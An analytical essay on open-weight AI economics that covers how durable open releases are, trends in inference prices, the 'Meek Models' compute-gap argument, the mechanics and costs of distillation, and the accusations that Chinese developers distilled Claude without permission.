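In *Open Weight Durability*, Betker (2026) argues that open releases depend on conditions that may not last. Training a large model is very expensive, and he is almost certain that no company recoups the cost of the open models it publishes. He attributes the releases to overinvestment in AI, the prestige of openness, lax regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. He doubts that a Chinese company would publish its weights if it overtook Claude and GPT. He notes that Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead.

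If Betker is right, open models will usually trail closed ones, because the companies that publish their weights are the ones that are behind. The lag might shrink, but a company that caught up would have a reason to stop publishing.

When competition between hosts pushes the price of a model down to the cost of serving it, nothing is left to pay for training the next one. Other hosts don't pay for training, so they can always undercut the developer. K3's licence is one way to make hosts contribute. It seems to have worked, but at the expense of K3's renters, who pay Moonshot's price almost everywhere.

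Betker thinks the most durable source of open models would be companies that earn money when people run them. He likes the idea of Nvidia building open models, since they give customers something to run on its chips. He would also like robot makers to publish their models, because they earn their money from the hardware. He also mentions developers giving away a model and charging for adapting it, as the American start-up Thinking Machines is trying to do, but he is unsure whether that can make a profit.

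### Who profits when open models spread

Investors first took K3 as bad news for the whole AI industry. Alphabet's shares fell 10% in the days after K3's debut, and Microsoft's and Amazon's fell too. Hindustan Times' *Open-weight AI won’t crimp demand for picks and shovels*, a column by Asa Fitch of the Wall Street Journal, argues that open models pose little threat to the owners of chips and data centres. Running an open model still takes accelerators, and cheaper AI may lead people to use so much more of it that total demand for compute rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

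The head of Fireworks, a large host, claims that a tenfold drop in cost produces a hundredfold increase in use, which would raise total spending tenfold. Fireworks sells tokens, so its head has an incentive to believe this, but the company does process more than 40 trillion of them a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

Chip makers have acted as if open models are good for business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, leads a group of companies that promotes open weights. The head of Cerebras, another chip maker, told Fitch there was no reason for chip stocks to fall when open models come out.

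The cloud companies can earn money from open models in two ways. A customer who switches from Gemini to an open model on Google's cloud still pays Google, and a host that rents its accelerators from a cloud company pays that company part of every sale. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) points out that companies that deploy open models themselves usually have to rent the chips from a cloud provider too.

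Open weights therefore take pricing power away from model developers but leave hardware owners in much the same position as before. Premise 2 still holds, though renters are better off than they would be with a single seller. Chip makers are also moving into distribution. In September Nvidia agreed to pay nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, so the leading seller of AI accelerators will also own the main site for downloading open models.

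## Falling inference prices and the claim that the gap closes

Competition between hosts can push the price of a model down only to the cost of serving it. Bigger savings come when a new, smaller model performs as well as an older, larger one. Many people therefore expect that a cheap model will soon do whatever the best model does today, and that the compute gap will close by itself.

Whether prices support the claim that the gap closes depends on which price one measures. The price of a token, the price of completing a task that AI can already do, and the price of having the best model attempt a task can move in different directions. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens per task because it reasons at greater length, each task costs 50% more.

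### The price of a token

The best-known figure comes from Stanford's AI Index. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI tracked several performance levels from April 2023 to March 2025 and found that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year. In a footnote to its 2026 newsletter *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI concedes that these figures leave out the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data, probably distorts them too.

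In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu estimated one ability score for each model from its benchmark results, then used a regression on these scores and 21,024 list prices to estimate the price of constant ability in each month. Economists use the same method for computers, which also improve from one model to the next.

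The price of any one model fell only 7% a year. Companies rarely cut a model's price after launch, but they release better models at similar prices, so the price of a given level of ability falls in steps. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

Zhu's estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten that link older models to newer ones show signs of possible contamination. Leaving them out hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it reduces the estimated yearly fall to about 30%, and most versions of the estimate are then consistent with no fall at all.

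The index also gives every listed model equal weight, including those that few people buy. Zhu had usage records for 56 models on one marketplace in 2025. The quality-adjusted price of these models fell sevenfold a year, and more than 20-fold when Zhu weighted each model by its share of tokens. Customers who look for good deals probably save much more than the main index suggests, although one marketplace in one year is limited evidence.

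### The price of a task that AI can already do

For most users, the cost of finishing a task matters more than the cost of a token. In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which counts all the tokens a model uses. They took five tests of mathematics, science and games and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. The cost of a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware.

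In one case, the price fell much faster than average. OpenAI's o3 answered about 81% of GPQA Diamond's science questions correctly, at $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, matched that score at $0.0004 a question.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* gives the average fall as 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and fivefold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until its competitors catch up. They also warn that developers may train models for these particular tests, and that customers don't switch to the cheapest model every time one appears.

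Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did a similar calculation for April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by token prices at the time, and kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They found that prices fell at rates from about fivefold a year on science and software to nearly twelvefold on competition mathematics. The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. Across all models, including those that were poor value, the falls were between 1.6-fold and sevenfold.

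Zhu also tried to measure the cost per task, but withdrew the first result. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the revised estimates don't show whether the cost rose or fell.

These rates make it possible to express a larger budget as a head start. If the cost of a task falls by the same factor every year, a user with less money can eventually do the same task, after a delay:

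head start in years = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

The table applies this to the two law firms that spend $300 and $30,000 a month.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly fall in price | Larger firm's head start |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model for a given score, five tests | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Best-value models, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 1.9 years |
| Best-value models, science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.8 years |
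| Best-value models, fixing software | 4.7-fold | 3.0 years |
| All listed models, price per token | 1.7-fold | 9.0 years |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a firm that shops around, and it depends on the number of tokens per task staying the same. The other estimates put the larger firm two or three years ahead, and that lead does not shrink unless prices begin to fall faster. Being able to afford the work first hardly matters for translating letters, but it could matter a great deal in a lawsuit between the two firms.

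### The price of the best model's work

The cost of using the best available model has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold each year. The records came partly from larger models and longer reasoning. On its highest setting, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

They then estimated how fast scores would have improved at a constant cost. On the science questions, progress was about half as fast. Cost mattered much less for software and mathematics. On the mathematics test, a model that cost $0.10 to run scored about the same as a $1 model had three months earlier.

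When both trends hold, a small user can fall further behind the best models even though everything they buy gets cheaper. Suppose any given ability becomes ten times cheaper each year, but each year's best model costs three times as much at release as the previous year's. Someone with a fixed budget then has to wait nearly six months longer after release to afford this year's best ability than last year's. If the price of a given ability instead falls fivefold each year and the release cost of the best model rises 18-fold, the wait grows by almost 22 months a year.

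The 18-fold rise may not last. Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-holders for each test, from a period when developers were just starting to use long reasoning. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's Fable 5 on its index at about a third of the cost.

### Why prices fall

*The Price of Progress* also estimates what caused the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues assume that competition keeps the price of open models close to the cost of running them. On the science questions, the cost of using the best-value open models fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4. They attribute the remaining factor of about 3.2 to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and mixture-of-experts designs.

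With closed models included, prices fell slightly faster, at 5.3-fold. The paper attributes the difference to competition, which forces companies to accept lower profits. In mathematics, the difference is much larger, 11.7-fold against 4.7-fold. All these estimates have wide intervals, so competition's share of the price decline is very uncertain.

Some of the savings come from better serving software. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-sized model, by 20%. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI credited Sol, which it had used to find calculations the servers could skip or do in advance. Zhu's data suggest that price cuts this large are unusual for an existing model.

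Newer models can also reach the same answer in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share, at roughly a third of the cost. Smaller models can now match earlier large ones, partly through distillation.

Hardware may contribute less to falling inference prices in future. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, and memory is scarce. A firm that owns its server also benefits from cheaper chips only once it buys them, while better software and smaller models help it straight away.

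### The "Meek Models" prediction

Falling prices close the gap in results only if extra compute brings less and less improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that it does in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). A "meek" model is one trained or run on a limited budget.

They start with training and measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token of a text, on average. A lower loss is better. They take this formula from earlier research on scaling laws:

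L = 1070 · C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7.

A dollar buys more effective compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so a developer with a constant budget gets 3.92 times as much effective compute each year. They also assume that the leading developer spends 3.57 times as much each year, which brings its growth in effective compute to about 14-fold. The spending assumption still looks reasonable, because Hindustan Times cites an Epoch estimate that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

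In their main example, both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. After t years, the difference in loss is

gap = 1070 · (10^20)^−0.155 · (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Years | Leader's budget, relative to the meek developer's | Meek model's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
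| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 336,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The leader's advantage grows at first and then shrinks, even though its budget keeps growing. To find the peak, Gundlach and colleagues set the rate of change of the gap to zero:

years to peak = ln(ln(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57) ÷ ln(1.4 × 2.8)) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658 ÷ 0.197 = 3.3

Whatever the starting budget, the leader's advantage always peaks 3.3 years after the meek developer's budget was enough for the best model of its time. By their estimate, $1,000 was enough in 2017, so the leader's advantage over a developer still spending $1,000 would have peaked around 2020.

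An older scaling law has an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, so returns to compute diminish more slowly. With that exponent, the last step becomes 0.658 ÷ 0.0725, or about 9 years, while Gundlach and colleagues give about 10. Their conclusion still holds, but it takes nearly three times as long to come true.

The formula also applies to two users whose budgets differ by a constant factor. Gundlach and colleagues assume, following Villalobos and Atkinson, that extra inference works like extra training. Where that holds, the larger law firm, with a hundred times the budget, always has half the smaller firm's loss above the floor. Better chips and algorithms reduce that loss by 19% a year for both firms, so the difference between them shrinks at the same rate.

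### A fixed budget for running a model

Most people never train a model, so the paper has a separate calculation for someone who only runs them. This user has a fixed budget per token, a cent per million tokens in the example, and chooses the largest model it covers. Gundlach and colleagues take the slowest of Epoch's early price trends, a ninefold drop per year, and assume that the size of the model this user can afford grows at the same rate.

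A tenfold price fall has a large effect because, under the scaling law the paper uses, a model with ten times as many parameters should also be trained on ten times as much text, which takes 100 times the compute. When running costs fall tenfold, the user can switch to a model trained with 100 times the compute and halve the loss above the floor.

Better algorithms add another factor of 2.8, so the effective training compute behind the user's model grows 9 × 9 × 2.8 = 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader's. Someone who could afford only a model a thousandth of the size of the leader's would catch up in about five years, and the advantage would then be zero because they could run the best model.

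Gundlach and colleagues admit that this calculation counts some algorithmic progress twice. A bigger problem is that it implies the best model gets about four times cheaper to run each year, because the model's size grows only 2.2-fold while a fixed budget pays for ninefold growth. But *The Price of Progress*, whose authors include Gundlach and both colleagues, found that the cost of running the best model on a test rose at least threefold a year. The calculation assumes that a model answers directly, but the best models now write long reasoning first.

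### What the loss formula leaves out

A gap in loss is hard to translate into a gap in ability. After ten years, the losses in the table differ by only 0.09, but the meek model's loss is about seven times as far above the floor as the leader's, and that ratio keeps growing. Whether the meek model has nearly caught up depends on whether ability follows the difference or the ratio.

Gundlach and colleagues offer two ways to judge the gap. One is how much text an ideal observer would need to see to be 95% sure which model predicts it better. Their formula, about 2.65 divided by the gap, gives 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years. The models become harder to tell apart, but 30 tokens is still only about two sentences. A real reader would need more text than an ideal observer.

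The other is to convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using an S-shaped curve. The advantage in scores also rises and then falls. No model in their data scored above 80%, so the curve flattens there, and any two good models get similar scores. They acknowledge that this convergence may reflect the test's ceiling more than the models' abilities.

Small differences in accuracy per step become larger on tasks with many steps. Suppose the leader's model gets each step right 99% of the time and the meek model 95%. On a task of 50 steps that all have to be right, the leader succeeds 61% of the time and the meek model 8%. If they later improve to 99.9% and 99.5%, the success rates become 95% and 78%. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern with MMLU scores, where the leader's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps grows.

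Their argument also assumes that every model learns from the same body of human text. A limited number of skills help to predict that text, so larger models run out of important ones to learn. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at tasks and rewards success. This can teach a model skills that nobody has written down, and the formula has no floor for those. The authors say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds in that case, or in contests, where a tiny lead may decide who wins.

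### The prediction and the 2026 data

The paper's data came from before mid-2025. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were rapidly catching up with the best models on a harder version of MMLU. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared open models of a fixed size with the best models overall, the gap looked constant or growing.

Prices and scores that Artificial Analysis published in July 2026, before OpenAI's price cuts, fit the idea of diminishing returns quite well. The costs of Terra, Luna and Fable 5 are approximate.

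| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | $0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3 |

Fable 5 cost about 15 times as much as Luna and scored nine points higher. After Luna's price cut, Fable 5 probably cost around 75 times as much. Luna matches the score of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, at about a thirteenth of the price per token. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, advises readers to discount the comparison because developers train to some extent on public benchmarks. The comparison also doesn't account for any difference in how many tokens the two models use.

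Harder tests give less support to the claim that the gap is closing. Only Astra solved anything in the Erdős test, and the gap Epoch measures between open and closed models has not narrowed either. The cheapest models seem to be catching up on the tasks most people use AI for, while the best ones keep their lead on tasks AI has only recently become able to do.

### Whether high costs persist

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that recent progress depends heavily on spending more each time a model runs. He argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to improve models, and that it helps mostly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. He estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match what 100 times as much inference achieves. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but somebody has to pay for the inference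 on every task.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for evidence in a chart that plots METR's estimates of task length against spending. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need to do it. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour by this measure.

At their cheapest point, which Ord calls the sweet spot, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots. Ord concludes that some work will become possible for AI well before it becomes economical, and that the delay will grow.

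He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and its prices for the OpenAI models are METR estimates that could be several times too high.

The Epoch AI newsletter agrees that hard tasks can be expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. Ord's related analysis of METR's tasks includes only models that were among the best available at their release, so it doesn't show how fast the same ability gets cheaper. The newsletter estimates that the price falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 10-fold rate, if copying a complex piece of economic software cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the price could be $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

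The newsletter also questions the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord read off two OpenAI charts that had no numbers on their horizontal axes. In one study, a better method of reinforcement learning more than doubled the gain from extra compute, though at a much smaller scale. In partial support of Ord, the author accepts that models below a certain size may never make good general agents, and that distilled models are often less reliable than their test scores suggest.

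Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes Ord's reading of the METR data. It compared the cost of each model with the cost of a human doing the same task, on tasks of a length that the model completes half the time, and found that the ratio has not risen from one leading model to the next. Even when Redwood capped spending at a thirty-second of the human cost, the length of task that models could handle doubled about every three months. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that a model can use more compute on the same task, or use more because the task is larger, and that only the first threatens to make AI uneconomical.

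Redwood's evidence is stronger on the narrow question of whether progress depends on unsustainable spending, because it tests the trend directly with a spending cap, but it doesn't show the law firms becoming more equal. One thirty-second of $120 an hour is $3.75. At that price, $300 a month pays for attempts at tasks worth 80 hours of human work, and $30,000 pays for 8,000 hours' worth. The $50,000 task is nearly within the larger firm's budget when it first becomes possible, while the smaller firm has to wait more than two years, even if the price falls tenfold a year.

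### How cheaper tokens raise total spending

Total spending rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If a tenfold price cut leads to five times as much use, spending halves. A hundredfold increase in use, which the head of Fireworks claims, would raise spending.

Searching for one incriminating email costs $6,000 with K3. The larger firm might pay for that once a month, in its most important case. If the price fell to $600, the firm could run a search in fifty cases, and its bill would rise to $30,000. The smaller firm could save up for two months and afford a full search for the first time. Both would gain, but the larger firm would use far more of the extra compute.

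Price cuts may also encourage people to use models in ways that require more computation. An agent calls the model many times to finish one job, while a chatbot might need only one call. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the inference cost of an agent-based process will rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite efficiency gains.

Spending on compute has risen while the price of a given level of model ability has fallen. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This does not prove that cheaper tokens caused the increase, since both companies also spend heavily on training and research, and customers buy more partly because the models can do more.

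In June 2026, Epoch projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If revenue falls short of their expectations, they may build less, and compute would stay scarce for longer.

If lower prices raise demand sharply, prices could then fall more slowly. If the shortage that Emberson and Sevilla warn of pushes everyday users onto smaller models, those users would not necessarily have less capable AI than they do now, since Epoch AI expects small models to match today's best ones soon. Their models would improve every year but still trail those that larger customers were already using.

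## Distillation of large models into smaller ones

Distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher, might let an organisation with little compute get much of a frontier model's ability without paying to train one. The student would also be cheaper to run than the teacher.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

Researchers use the word distillation for two methods. In the original one, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose a contract begins "The tenant must give", and treat each word as one token. The teacher puts 70% on "written", 25% on "reasonable" and 5% on "prior", while the untrained student puts 50%, 30% and 20% on them. The loss measures the difference:

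loss = sum over all tokens of [teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)]

In this case the loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.3) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.2) = 0.12. A perfect match would give zero. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss at every position in a large body of text.

In the other method, the teacher writes text and the student learns to predict it, as in ordinary training:

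loss = −ln(student's probability of the token that the teacher wrote)

The loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 if the teacher wrote "written" and 1.20 if it wrote "reasonable". Training adds up this loss over every token of an answer. *HEAL* (2026) includes both the teacher's reasoning and its final answer in the sum, so the student has to learn the steps as well as the result.

The table shows the student's probabilities after one training step with each method. A step moves the student's score for each word by the difference between the target and the student's probability.

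| Next word | Teacher | Student at first | After a step on the probabilities | After a step on the text "written" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| written | 70% | 50% | 57% | 68% |
| reasonable | 25% | 30% | 27% | 18% |
| prior | 5% | 20% | 16% | 14% |

The text method pushed "reasonable" well below the teacher's 25%, because the student was trained only on the word the teacher happened to write. Other examples, in which the teacher writes "reasonable", would push it back up. Over many examples, the average loss from text is 0.87, which is the 0.12 from before plus 0.75 for the teacher's unpredictability. No student can remove the 0.75, so both methods push the student toward the same result, but learning from text is noisier.

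Matching a student's probabilities to the teacher's requires the teacher's weights or unusually detailed output from its service. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) explains that developers who distil reasoning mostly use text, because closed models often don't reveal their probabilities. Different families of models also split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't correspond. Developers usually give the teacher questions with known answers, discard attempts that end in a wrong answer, and train the student on the rest.

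A teacher can also grade the student's answers. The News, a Pakistani newspaper carrying a Reuters report, describes distillation in just this way.

### What distillation costs

In the best-known early case, DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, in January 2025, together with several smaller models distilled from it. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. According to a footnote, the smaller models had access to R1's probabilities, but the use of written examples suggests that they were trained on its text instead.

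By a rough calculation, this took only a small share of the total compute. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, and training on one takes about six, because training also computes how to adjust each weight. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, and the largest student in Epoch's comparison has 32 billion. The last two rows are based on assumed figures of 10 trillion tokens for the student's original training and 16 attempts at each of 800,000 problems for reinforcement learning.

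| Stage | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| Training R1 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 4 × 10^24 |
| R1 writes 4 billion tokens | 3 × 10^20 |
| The student learns from them once | 8 × 10^20 |
| Reinforcement learning afterwards | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| The student's original training | 2 × 10^24 |

Generating the examples and training the students on them took less than a three-thousandth of the compute that went into R1. But DeepSeek's students were existing models, mainly versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and on these assumptions their original training used about half as much compute as R1. Distillation therefore takes little compute for a developer who starts from a good open model, but it saves much less for one who has to train the student from scratch.

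In the table, the reinforcement learning that follows distillation takes 15 times as much compute as the distillation itself, and a developer who wants an agent that can work with many kinds of software needs far more attempts. Epoch AI thinks developers with little compute will still have to build the practice tasks and do this training themselves, since copying a stronger model's answers rarely produces good reasoning across a wide range of tasks. Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, a Swedish summary of an article in The Economist, reports that American AI companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from about 5% in early 2024.

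A small organisation can afford to generate the examples. At the speed Spheron measured for K3.1 Pro, one server with eight B300s could generate 4 billion tokens in about 22 days, for roughly $29,000 in rent. At Moonshot's list price, the same number of tokens from K3 would cost $60,000.

### How much ability the student gets

Among DeepSeek's distilled models, the smaller ones are less capable. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems. GPQA consists of the science questions discussed earlier, on which guessing would score 25%.

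| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student scores close to R1 on MATH but 22 points below it on GPQA and 24 below it on AIME, so MATH alone understates the gap. The smallest student scores only nine points above random guessing on GPQA.

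Epoch AI also estimated how much more pre-training compute a model trained in the ordinary way would need to match the students: several times more on GPQA and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. Because these estimates vary so much between tests, Epoch distrusts them and looks for models that keep their ability across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than their teachers, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute several-fold, but would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept its teacher's full range of abilities.

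Distillation also seems not to help enough when the student model is below a certain size. *Stratos* (2025) tested an automated system for distilling models in the cloud, using a 72-billion-parameter teacher and a target score on school mathematics problems. Student models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters missed the target even after distillation, so the system chose one with 3 billion.

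**Facts transfer less well than reasoning.** OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require recalling many facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a 1-billion-parameter student distilled during mid-training, the stage between pretraining and final tuning. The larger teachers, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, knew more facts than the student, so missing knowledge in the teachers can't explain the result. The trade-off also appeared in a 360-million-parameter student from a different model family. A law firm's small model might therefore learn to analyse a contract much as K3 would, but have to look up cases that K3 remembers.

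Results on tasks unlike the training data are mixed. In *Stratos*, students trained on school mathematics also improved on AIME problems they hadn't practised. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter student on 44 tasks of a kind it hadn't trained on. The teacher completed 20 of them in one attempt, while the student completed 9 in one run and 11 in another. The student completed 14 tasks in at least one of its two runs, or 70% of the teacher's total, so a second attempt closed part of the gap.

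Student models also pick up their teachers' weaknesses. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), distillation from a science model raised a student's score on the target task from 19 to 31. When the researchers first trained the teacher very heavily on that task, both the teacher and its student did even better on it but much worse on everything else.

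The strongest available teacher may not be the best choice, because a small model may be unable to follow a clever argument that a large one handles easily. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests for this by showing the student the beginning of a teacher's correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the problem from there. The length of the reasoning matters too. *Interaction Scaling* limited the reasoning in its training examples to different lengths and tested the resulting students on 18 hard tasks. The student succeeded on eight tasks (44%) with 1,500 characters of reasoning, three (17%) with 3,000 characters and one (6%) with none. With so few tasks, the best length is uncertain.

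*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found that the best teacher depends on the task, even for models small enough to run on a phone. A student of a reasoning model wrote the best summaries, scoring 75 against 71 for the student of a larger teacher. The larger teacher's student was best at sorting texts into categories, scoring 66 against 58 for the next best. An organisation with a narrow purpose can pick its teacher accordingly, but the choice is harder for one that wants a general assistant.

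### Whether developers with little compute can keep up

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI asks whether these savings are large enough for developers with a tenth of the compute to compete with the leaders. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch considers three ways to make up the difference and judges each by whether it helps poorer developers more than richer ones, since equal gains would leave the gap unchanged.

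Of the three options, only inventing better algorithms or preparing better data could take a poorer developer past the frontier. Scarcity of compute may encourage bold experiments, and DeepSeek has produced several widely admired techniques. But testing an idea at scale also takes compute, and some algorithms save more compute as training runs get larger. Richer companies can also pay researchers more, with junior researchers earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The main breakthroughs behind today's models came from Google and OpenAI, and Epoch doubts that poorer developers will innovate faster.

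Copying other companies' innovations can help a developer catch up but not take the lead. Copying happens quickly, and several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, though its version scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the rival would keep improving. The companies being copied also learn from the others, especially from developers who publish their models.

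Distillation is the most promising way to save compute, but it too mainly helps developers catch up. Epoch guesses that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. A developer that only wants to match frontier models on a few skills can save much more. Catching up may also help a developer overtake the frontier later, though it would still need an innovation of its own.

Epoch AI admits that the evidence is limited, and a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change the conclusion. The gap could also widen while the difference in compute stays the same, because companies with more compute can run more copies of the best models on their own research, as Anthropic already does with its 30,000 agents.

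### The accusations against Chinese developers

Developers routinely distill their own models, and both Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and its Chinese critics call the technique legitimate. Anthropic and these critics disagree about developers who collect a competitor's output without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

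On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

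Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, accuses seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
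| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Not every exchange is a training example. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI used for MiniMax, the total would be about 1.5 trillion tokens, several hundred times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept answers for training. If so, customers who used those developers' own services had less privacy than they would have had with an independent host running the same open model.

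Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic identified the companies from its own account records, though it says industry partners confirmed some of the February findings. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and uses the accusations to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. The US government has since made similar claims. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. CyberScoop reports that the agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

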